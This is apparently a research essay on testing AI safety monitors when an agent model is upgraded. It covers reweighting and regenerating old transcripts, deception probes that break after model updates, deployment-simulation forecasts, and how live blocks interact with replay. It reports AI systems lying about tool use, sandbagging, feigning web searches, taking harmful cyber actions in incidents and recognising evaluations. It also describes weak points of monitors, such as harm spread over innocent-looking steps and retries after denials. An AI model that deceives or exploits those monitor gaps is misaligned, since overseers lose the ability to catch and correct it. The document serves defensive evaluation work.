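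A standard deviation of 0.3 per step is probably too low, since one step may contain hundreds of words. Landesberg and Narayan calculated weights for single chat answers to 4,961 questions. The effective sample was 0.7% of the answers for the larger Llama model and 0.6% for the changed prompt, or about 30 answers each. The weight for an agent run is the product of many such weights.

Evidence from agents also suggests that models differ widely at each step. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, interrupted software-repair runs 30% of the way through and let a different model continue from the same history. The new model's first command differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the original model continued. Gonuguntla argues that importance weights would collapse over 50 steps, and that coverage fails too, because an agent can write any text and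 the old model gives almost no probability to most of what a new one would write. The models had only 4 and 14 billion parameters, and two larger models from the same family might differ less.

A live monitor that judges an action at step 10 has read nothing later, so the weight for that verdict needs only the first ten ratios. Dropping the later ratios raises the effective fraction in the example above from 1.1% to 41%. An offline monitor that reads the finished run needs all the ratios. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that shortened weights do not always reduce the variance, so a team should calculate the effective sample size with both the full and the shortened weights.

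Smoothing the weights can raise the effective sample size without making the estimates rank models correctly. Landesberg and Narayan smoothed their weights until the effective sample size for every new model was above 80%, but the weighted estimates put pairs of models in the right order only 47% of the time, about as often as guessing. Only 19% to 49% of the old answers were typical of what the new models would write, and smoothing could not add the kinds of answers that were missing. When the new models wrote fresh answers and the calibrated judge scored them, the order was right 94% of the time.

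### When the probabilities are unavailable

Developers who have both models' weights can run the recorded text through each model and get the probability it assigns to each token. People who use a model through a company's service often cannot. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports that some commercial services return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens and others return none. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support returning these probabilities. In a thread on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user could get them from an older Gemini model but not from the two named in the title.

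Even when probabilities are available, they may be wrong. Landesberg and Narayan also compared a model with itself, using the same prompt and a different random seed. All the weights should have been equal, but the effective sample size was only 26%. They suspect differences in how the service splits text into tokens, among other causes.

The probability of a command is also hard to calculate when the transcript omits the reasoning before it, because it is an average over every line of reasoning that could have led to that command. A team could estimate it by sampling each model many times from the same prefix, but those samples would include the new model's actions, and the team could test the monitor on them directly.

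Evaluators can also estimate the old agent's probabilities from the transcripts. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using estimated probabilities often gives more accurate results than using the true ones, because the estimates correct for chance in which actions the sample contains. Estimation is harder for language-model agents, which rarely face exactly the same history twice. An archive may also mix transcripts from several prompts, settings and agent versions, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so there may be no single old agent whose probabilities can be estimated.

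Weighting by type is therefore more practical for most long agent runs. It needs only a few proportions, and a reviewer can check whether the types make sense.

### Behaviour that the record does not contain

Weighting the old agent's transcripts cannot correct for a behaviour that the agent never showed, because no transcript contains it. Collecting more of the old agent's runs does not help either. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that importance weighting in general has this limit, because if the old policy never takes an action in some situation, its logs will never show that action in that situation.

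The most a team can do with old transcripts is to calculate a range. If a share *u* of the new agent's harmful runs is of unknown types, and the monitor misses a share *m* of the known types, then

(1 − *u*) × *m* ≤ miss rate ≤ (1 − *u*) × *m* + *u*

With *m* at 8.5% and *u* at 20%, the miss rate could be anywhere from 6.8% to 26.8%. Testing more known cases makes *m* more precise but leaves the range almost as wide. Narrowing it requires transcripts of the new behaviour, either recorded from the new agent or synthesised by someone who anticipated that behaviour.

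A study of lie detectors from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests that a monitor's performance on known types does not predict its performance on unknown ones. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples of models lying or telling the truth in 12 settings, such as denying an ability, agreeing with a user's mistake or inventing a reason for an answer. They then trained Gemma 3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie.

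The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the untrained model. Detectors trained on other lies rarely recognised sandbagging. But a detector trained on one form of sandbagging, in which a model claimed it couldn't read pictures made of text characters, also detected deliberately bad chess moves. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface features of each setting instead of a general sign of deception.

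One possible explanation for earlier failures of this kind was that detectors had learned from off-policy lies. Hopkins and colleagues trained on the models' own lies and the gap remained, so on-policy data alone does not close it. Some of the gap may come from the labels, a quarter of which changed when a stronger model checked them. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no training. A general prompted monitor may therefore work better on a new agent than one trained on the old agent's transcripts, even if the trained monitor scores higher on the existing test set.

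### Monitors that read the agent's activations

Some monitors read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The most common kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation at a chosen layer by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text.

An ordinary transcript doesn't include activations, so to test a probe on one, a team runs the recorded text through the model again without generating anything and applies the probe to the resulting activations. The team needs the exact text the model processed, including the reasoning and the markers that separate turns. It must also choose whether to run the text through the old model or the new one. The old model should reproduce the original activations almost exactly, but the new one produces different activations from the same text.

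Old transcripts are therefore more informative for a probe than for a text monitor, because rescoring them with the new model can reveal whether the upgrade damaged the probe. Three measurements help to separate the causes.

| Model that reads the text | Model that wrote it | What the result includes |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The probe's original performance |
| New | Old | The effect of the new weights |
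| New | New | The effect of the new weights and the new agent's behaviour |

The middle measurement needs care when the probe is meant to detect deception. The old model may have known its statement was false when it wrote it. The new model is only reading the statement, so its activations may lack whatever the probe detects in a model that is lying.

Early results with probes were promising. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, an Apollo Research study, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple examples, such as role-play, and tested them on more realistic cases in which Llama 3.3 70B hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The areas under the curve were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still considered this insufficient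 as a robust defence. They also tested only one model, so it remains unclear whether a probe would still work after an upgrade.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, updated two small open models without changing the probes that monitored them. Storing the weights with less numerical precision, a common way to save money, lowered the probes' area under the curve by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Further training did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sounded unsafe were the most stable. New probes trained on the updated models recovered nearly all the loss, so most of the information was still in the models but the old probes no longer detected it correctly.

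The area under the curve can also barely change while the monitor fails. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts, probe and threshold fixed and replaced only the model. When they replaced an untuned version of Mistral 7B with its instruction-following version, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. When they updated one instruction-following version to the next, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The area under the curve changed by less than 0.006 in both cases.

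This can happen because the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold. If an update lowers every score by ten points, the order of the scores stays the same, but many harmful prompts drop below the threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. Most of the large changes came from turning an untuned model into an instruction-following one, which is a bigger step than a typical upgrade. Among nine later-stage updates, the rate at least doubled or at least halved in three.

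The results of these two studies differ on how much the ranking itself suffers, which may be partly because their probes read the model at different positions. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for who had written a text carried over from untuned to fully trained models with little loss when they read positions within the text, but only partially when they read the position where the model forms its answer. The first two studies also used different updates and tasks, so this explanation needs a direct test.

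Shire and Kim corrected the false alarm rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. This method needs no new labels, and it brought the rate to within about 2% of its target. It does not guarantee the old catch rate, so the team still has to measure that on labelled harmful transcripts. The old labels for harmful requests or commands remain valid because the text has not changed.

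Another repair maps the new model's activations back onto the old model's, using unlabelled text run through both. In Duan's tests, this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, judged by the area under the curve. One such method that Shire and Kim tried preserved the ranking, but the false alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, so a team that uses this repair should set the threshold again afterwards. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which moved probes between different families of models, found that a closer match between activations did not necessarily make the probes work better.

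All these upgrade tests used models far smaller than the leading ones, and mostly short texts rather than long agent transcripts. They justify retesting a probe whenever the model's weights change, but they do not show how large the effect would be in a current agent.

### Checks on the new agent

The easiest check is to give the new agent ordinary work and have the monitor score the runs, which should be harmless. If the monitor flagged 1% of the old agent's harmless runs, it should flag about 20 of 2,000 runs from the new one. Forty flags would be far more than chance explains, so the team should read the flagged runs to see whether the new agent's style is causing false alarms or the agent is doing more harm.

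A sharp fall in false alarms is also a warning sign. The Mistral update that halved the catch rate cut the false alarm rate to about a twentieth of its old value. A team that checked only for extra false alarms would have mistaken the update for an improvement.

Counting how many scores cross the threshold works better for this check than testing for any difference between the old and new score distributions. Shire and Kim tried both on stored harmless prompts. Counting detected 94% of the harmful shifts and correctly passed 89% of the rest. Testing for any difference detected 97% but passed only 54%, because it also flagged changes that did not matter.

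The team should then compare scores separately for each type of behaviour. For harmful types it needs new examples, which it can get by prompting the new agent to misbehave or by regenerating steps from recorded prefixes. A drop in scores can reveal a problem before the miss rate rises. If disguised data leaks used to score around 75 and now score around 55, a monitor with a threshold of 50 may still catch most of them, but it would miss a slightly subtler leak.

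Neither check will find a harmful behaviour that nobody has thought of and the monitor does not flag. To find one, people have to read a sample of unflagged runs. If they read 300 random ones and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of unflagged runs are harmful. Nearly 10,000 of a million unflagged runs could still be harmful. The team can improve its chances by also sampling runs that differ from the old transcripts, such as those with new tools, unusual sequences of commands or much longer scripts.

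Reviewers need an option to record that a harmful run fits none of the existing types. Without it, they may file a new behaviour under the nearest old label, and the team will then apply a miss rate that it measured on a different behaviour.

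## Regenerating the next step with the new model

A developer can have the new model continue the old agent's recorded prefixes, instead of reweighting what the old agent did. This method, called regeneration, can produce behavior the old model never showed. OpenAI calls it deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release.

### How deployment simulation works

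Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's response.
2. Have the new model write the next response in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
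3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle on a grader for each (a language model with a fixed prompt), and count the responses it flags. The share of flagged responses is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

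The tests used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the main results are about chat, not long agent runs.

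Of the graders' 20 categories, eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine covered misaligned behaviour, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished work. Williams and colleagues regenerated only one response per conversation, because simulating several turns had not meaningfully improved the estimates in early experiments.

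### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler forecasts. One used Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI evaluation that covers nine of the harmful-content categories and is built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one.

| Test | Deployment simulation | Simpler forecast |
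|---|---|---|
| Right direction, harmful-content rates that changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 (Challenging Prompts) |
| Right direction, all harmful-content changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 (Challenging Prompts) |
| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4, nine categories | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 (Challenging Prompts) |
| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4, all categories | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 (unchanged rates) |

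The first two rows combine three releases. Three of Challenging Prompts' six errors in the first row were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the evaluation could not predict a change in either direction. Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000 responses, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

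The correlation is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because some categories are over a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that identifies the common ones will correlate well with the real rates. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

A formal test also found no overall advantage over unchanged rates. Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would do better, along with a rule for scoring each forecast:

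score = −(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) ÷ *N*

Here *p* is the forecast rate, and the grader flagged *K* of *N* real responses. A lower score is better because it means the real count was less surprising under the forecast. On average, deployment simulation scored slightly worse than forecasting unchanged rates (*p*-value 0.66).

A few common categories largely determined this result. Deployment simulation forecast a rate of 127 per 100,000 for fabricated facts, when the real rate was 322 and GPT-5.2's had been 268. Without that category, it would have had the better average. But much of its success also came from one category, lying about tools, where it forecast 198 and the real rate was 207, up from 65.

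Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After improving the simulation, they registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The new forecasts initially seemed to beat a forecast of unchanged rates, though not significantly (*p* = 0.20). The team then found that it had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the unchanged-rates forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the error removed the apparent advantage.

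Williams and colleagues point out that deployment simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody can tell in advance which categories will have them. Assuming no change is also bound to do badly on categories selected because their rates changed.

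### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web, a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking. According to Williams and colleagues, an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have found this before release. Rescoring or reweighting old GPT-5 transcripts could not have found it, because the behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1.

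The method was much worse at forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

Calculator hacking, which was fairly common, is also the only evidence of how well the audit finds new misbehaviour. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurred more than about three times per 100,000 responses, but this assumes that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample.

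### Separating the sources of error

A simulation's prefixes come from older conversations, so they contain the old model's replies and users' requests from that time. Its environment also differs from the real product, for example in the software that runs the model or the results that tools return. Williams and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by adding a third measurement after GPT-5.4's release.

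| Measurement | Model that responds | Source of the prefixes | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the forecast) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 conversations | Simulated |
| B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 conversations | Simulated |
| C (the real rate) | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 conversations | Real |

Only the prefixes differ between A and B, and only the environment differs between B and C. The total error is the product of the two:

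A ÷ C = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ C)

Suppose A is 12 per 100,000, B is 20 and C is 60. The forecast is then five times too low, with a factor of 3 due to the environment and a factor of 1.7 due to the old prefixes. If the old prefixes had instead raised A to 33, the forecast would be only 1.8 times too low and would look fairly accurate, even though the environment was just as unrealistic.

In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the old prefixes would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must have made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected.

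This is encouraging for replay tests, because software is easier to fix than the age of a recording. But the result comes from chat conversations with closely related models from one company. An agent's prefix can contain hundreds of the old model's actions, which could influence the new model far more than a few chat replies would. The 2.5 is also a net figure, so the effects of the old model's replies and of changes in what users asked may have partly cancelled each other out.

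A team can measure the environment's effect before release by regenerating the current model's responses to its own recorded prefixes and comparing them with the original responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of 1.2x. OpenAI then compared simulated GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, with simulated GPT-5.5, not with GPT-5.5's real rates. Any bias that affects both models equally cancels out, but a badly simulated browser could still distort the result if one model browses more than the other.

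Two changes in harmful content were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and harmful mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so either change could still be due to chance.

OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much for them to be comparable with the real rates. To avoid this, a team has to keep the whole old simulation, as well as the graders, until it has checked the forecast.

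### Drift during a deployment

Rates of misbehaviour also change while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the median variation within a model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. OpenAI updated its instructions to the models during these deployments, so not all of the variation came from users.

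Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period to get a wide variety, but they now think using only the most recent conversations might have worked better. Drift is also a reason to run the old and new models on the same prefixes, since a difference between last month's rate and this month's may have little to do with the model.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They regenerated the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

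*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes a similar test with five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at about the same rate on WildChat as in real use, even though the conversations were years older than the model. But overall, prediction errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. WildChat is therefore a poor source of prefixes for testing a monitor of coding agents.

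Outside researchers usually cannot see a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. The increase can be larger for particular behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because graders can learn little about a model's doubts from a confident answer.

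### Restarting incident transcripts with nine models

Few randomly chosen conversations lead to harm. Anthropic instead restarted models just before the most harmful moments in three of its cybersecurity incidents. It cut the Mythos 5 transcript where the model was about to commit to publishing a malicious package, the internal research model's transcript where the model began to approach neighbouring systems, and the Opus 4.7 transcript where the model first found the real company. Nine models each wrote the next turn many times. The table gives the approximate share of turns that did not go ahead with the attack, for the original model and two newer ones.

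| Transcript | Original model | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The newer models usually did better. But on the internal research model's own transcript, Opus 5 backed off less often than the research model did. Anthropic also restarted this transcript at the later point where the research model had recognised a real company and stopped. Within ten actions, the research model stopped again in 5.5% of runs, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14% and Opus 5 in none.

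A developer who tested Opus 5 on only the first transcript would have concluded that the problem was solved, while one who used only the second would have seen no improvement. On the second transcript, the older models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, more often than either newer model.

The comparison also favours the newer models, because it uses only situations that the original models handled badly.

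Anthropic warns that these results don't reliably predict how the newer models would behave, because the context is full of another model's actions and each model mostly wrote only one turn. It recommends running the models from the beginning in a similar environment. In its simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

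Opus 5 never went ahead at the cut point in the Mythos 5 transcript, but it caused severe simulated harm in almost a third of full runs. The tests differ in that an automated tester steered the full runs towards misbehaviour. A full run also gives a model many chances to go wrong, instead of the one it gets in a single regenerated turn.

Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that the earlier actions in a prefix can strongly affect the next one. When a user message reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time. When the same reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two incidents. It is unclear whether a new model would be equally influenced by actions a different model took.

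### Can models tell that the context is not their own?

A model that recognises a replay as a test may behave better than it would in real use. To measure this risk, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue its own recorded conversations, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was real or part of an evaluation. The copies labelled 5.12% of these simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and between 98.9% and 100% of traditional evaluations.

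GPT-5.2 also rarely wrote in its chain of thought that someone was testing its alignment (in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones). Recorded conversations therefore look realistic to the model. But GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies itself, so the test does not show how a new model would react to an old model's replies.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting text that a model had not written, called a prefill, into its turns. They began with harmless preferences on which each model gave consistent answers, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted an argument for the opposite choice, checked whether the model returned to its usual answer, and asked it afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its text.

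Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never mistook unaltered text for an insertion. With the strongest prompting tested, it recognised 95% of insertions into its reasoning. It often returned to its usual answer without identifying the inserted text. A model can therefore act differently after a prefill without reporting it.

The results for agents are harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues inserted seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of them. But they had no comparable misaligned actions that Opus 4.5 had taken itself, so the model may disown bad behaviour whether or not it was its own. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim successful runs than failed ones.

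Some of the clues came from the replay software. AISI's Inspect framework added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a sign that the text was not its own, and removing them substantially changed its answers. A team that regenerates agent steps should therefore compare the exact text sent to the model with the text it would receive in a live run.

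Wang and colleagues also replaced single replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to tell the replacements from the originals. Opus 4.6 did best, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. When the models were only asked to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement. Searching the chain of thought for such remarks would therefore miss most cases where a model could have recognised foreign text.

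Text that a model didn't write can also affect it even if the model doesn't explicitly recognise the text as foreign. Asvin G. and Lindsey (*From Simulation to Enaction*, 2026) measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours a few. Entropy was three to four times lower when models continued their own text than when they continued text from elsewhere. Five models from different developers each had lower entropy on their own answers than on the others' answers to the same questions.

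A new model may therefore choose its next step less predictably after an old model's actions than after its own. If so, regenerated steps could include actions that the model would rarely take in a live run. Asvin G. and Lindsey used older models and simple prompts, and they do not know how the effect works in agent transcripts, where the model's own text alternates with tool results.

Old prefixes caused only a small error in OpenAI's forecasts, which suggests that these effects matter little for chat when one model directly succeeds the other. For agents, a team can check by recording a few runs of the new model in a test environment, then regenerating steps from both those runs and similar runs by the old model. If the new model's harmful actions are much more common after one kind of prefix, the old prefixes do not represent the new model's own runs well. Cutting transcripts early also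 helps, because the prefixes then contain fewer of the old model's actions.

### What a monitor test gains

Regeneration gives a monitor new actions to score. In the branch example, a team could cut the transcript just before the delete command and have the new model write the next step 100 times. Here is one possible result, with invented numbers.

| Next step | Times written | Flagged by the monitor |
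|---|---|---|
| Deletes the remote branches directly | 30 | 29 |
| Deletes them through a script | 10 | 4 |
| Lists the local branches | 45 | 2 |
| Asks the user which branches to delete | 15 | 1 |

The monitor misses 7 of the 40 harmful steps, or 17.5%, mostly because it does poorly on scripts. Rescoring the old transcript would have tested only the one direct command. The team now knows that the new model sometimes writes scripts and has examples for improving the monitor.

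The 17.5% applies only to this situation. As with repeated runs of a monitor, 100 samples from one prefix can't replace 100 different prefixes, but they are useful for finding unusual responses to a situation already known to be dangerous.

Regenerating a single step works for testing a live monitor, but an offline monitor needs a complete run. Continuing the run requires tool results that the recording may not contain. Even for a live monitor, the test only partly reflects the new agent's behaviour, because the earlier tool calls in the monitor's input still come from the old agent. If the new agent spreads a harmful action over several innocent-looking steps, regenerating one of them will not show whether the monitor recognises the action as a whole.

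The number of flags alone does not show how well a monitor works. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which its new GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also behaved better in other OpenAI tests. Without those tests, the fall in flags could have meant that the monitor caught a smaller share of the misbehaviour. For example, if one model misbehaves in 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 80% of them, the monitor raises 800 correct flags. If another model misbehaves in 800 tasks and the monitor catches 50%, it raises 400. The number of flags halves, but misbehaviour falls by only a fifth, and the monitor misses 400 cases instead of 200.

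### Grader errors

Nobody has labelled the new responses, and the old labels don't apply to them. If a model grades them, its mistakes affect every result. The share of responses that it flags is

flagged share = *h* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*) × *f*

where *h* is the true share of harmful responses, *m* is the grader's miss rate and *f* is its false alarm rate.

Suppose 10 of 100,000 responses are harmful, and the grader flags eight of those along with 20 harmless ones. If a team used these 28 responses as its harmful test cases, a monitor that caught the eight harmful ones and correctly passed the other 20 would appear to have a miss rate of 71%. The test would also leave out the two harmful responses that the grader missed.

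Checking the forecast after release does not reveal these mistakes, because OpenAI uses the same graders before and after. A grader that misses half of all lies about tools will miss about half in both measurements, so the forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release even though both are about half the true rate. The close agreement in OpenAI's results shows that the method can predict what the graders will flag. As with any labels from a model, people still have to check a sample that includes unflagged responses.

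The grader's miss rate can also change with the model. Williams and colleagues warn that graders often depend on the chain of thought to recognise deception, and that future models may reason less openly. The measured rate of deception would then fall even if the model deceived users as often as before.

### Behaviour too rare for the sample

OpenAI says its simulations cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

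Testing a monitor takes more examples of a behaviour than noticing that the behaviour exists. If 10 in 100,000 responses are harmful, a team needs about two million prefixes to get 200 harmful responses. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as already described for random audits. A monitor team could take more prefixes in which the agent has permission to delete data or send messages outside the company.

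Regenerating the next step does not help if the new agent has abilities the old one lacked. If it is the first version that can make payments, no old prefix will include a payment tool, so the team needs new situations to see how it misuses one.

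## When a run leaves the recording

Rescoring suits an offline monitor, which can't have affected the run, but a live monitor changes the run it is judging. If it blocks step 12, the action never takes effect and the agent reads a denial instead of a result. The recorded steps from 13 onward no longer apply, because they come from a run in which step 12 went ahead.

Many recordings come from runs that already had a live monitor. Such a recording stays valid until the old and new monitors first give different verdicts on an action.

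| Old monitor | New monitor | What the recording still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed the action | Allows it | The next step |
| Allowed the action | Blocks it | Nothing after this action |
| Blocked the action | Allows it | Nothing after this action, including its result |
| Blocked the action | Blocks it | The next step, if the agent would get the same denial |

Some live monitors also reuse earlier verdicts. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, when a sandboxed command requests network access, auto mode can reuse its last verdict on the same host. An approval lasts until new content enters the conversation. A denial usually lasts until the end of the turn, or for the rest of the run if nobody is there to start a new turn. A replay that scores each request separately could therefore produce different verdicts from the live system.

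### Two monitors with the same flag rate

Suppose the branch accident had taken 20 steps. The agent inspects the repository in the first 11 and deletes ten remote branches in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. We rescore the run with two fictional monitors that each flag four steps.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged | 12, 14, 16, 18 | 17, 18, 19, 20 |
| Share of steps flagged | 20% | 20% |
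| Branches lost before the first block | 0 | 50 |
| Branches lost if we delete only the flagged steps from the recording | 50 | 50 |
| Most flags in a row | 1 | 4 |

If the first block ends the task, monitor A saves every branch and monitor B saves 40 of them. Deleting the flagged steps and keeping the rest makes the two monitors look equally good, but it assumes that the agent would ignore every denial and carry on exactly as recorded. Counting consecutive flags is even more misleading. If the user is brought in after three blocks in a row, this would appear to happen at step 19 with monitor B and never with monitor A, even though monitor A's first block comes much earlier.

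The recording reliably shows where the first block falls, whether that block is correct, and how much harm came before it. Monitor B's loss of 50 branches is therefore a minimum, while Monitor A's loss depends on what the agent does after step 12. If a monitor sends milder flags to a reviewer without stopping the agent, the recording also reliably shows any false alarms before the first block.

To find out what an agent does after a monitor blocks an action, a team needs a *continuation*, a new stretch of the run that begins at the block. Without one, the team can't tell how much harm the block prevents, how often the agent retries, whether the agent still finishes its task, or how much work the monitor creates for people.

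When verdicts vary between runs, the position of the first block varies too. If the monitor flags step *t* in a share *fₜ* of its runs, independently of its other verdicts, then

P(first block at step *t*) = *fₜ* × Π (1 − *fₛ*)

where the product covers every earlier step *s*. A monitor that flags each of the nine deletions 30% of the time would block at least one of them in 96% of runs. But on average, the agent would delete about 22 branches before the first block.

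False alarms also shorten the useful part of a recording. If false alarms occur independently at auto mode's measured rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 500 checked actions has about an 87% chance of at least one. Most recordings of that length would stop being valid before the end.

Monitors that end the task at the first flag, such as Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts, avoid most of these problems because there is no later behaviour to predict. Rescoring the recorded transcripts therefore shows nearly all of what would have happened, though with these monitors each false alarm ends the entire run.

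### How auto mode responds to repeated blocks

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the denial as a tool result and can try something else until the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. Anthropic chose this design partly because ending a long session over a false alarm would be a serious nuisance. A false alarm should instead require only one retry, after which the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Rescoring can count the false alarms but can't show whether the agent recovers from them.

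The details of the rule also affect the outcome. According to Anthropic's documentation, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total for the session. When either count reaches its limit, auto mode pauses and the user decides whether to allow the action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes.

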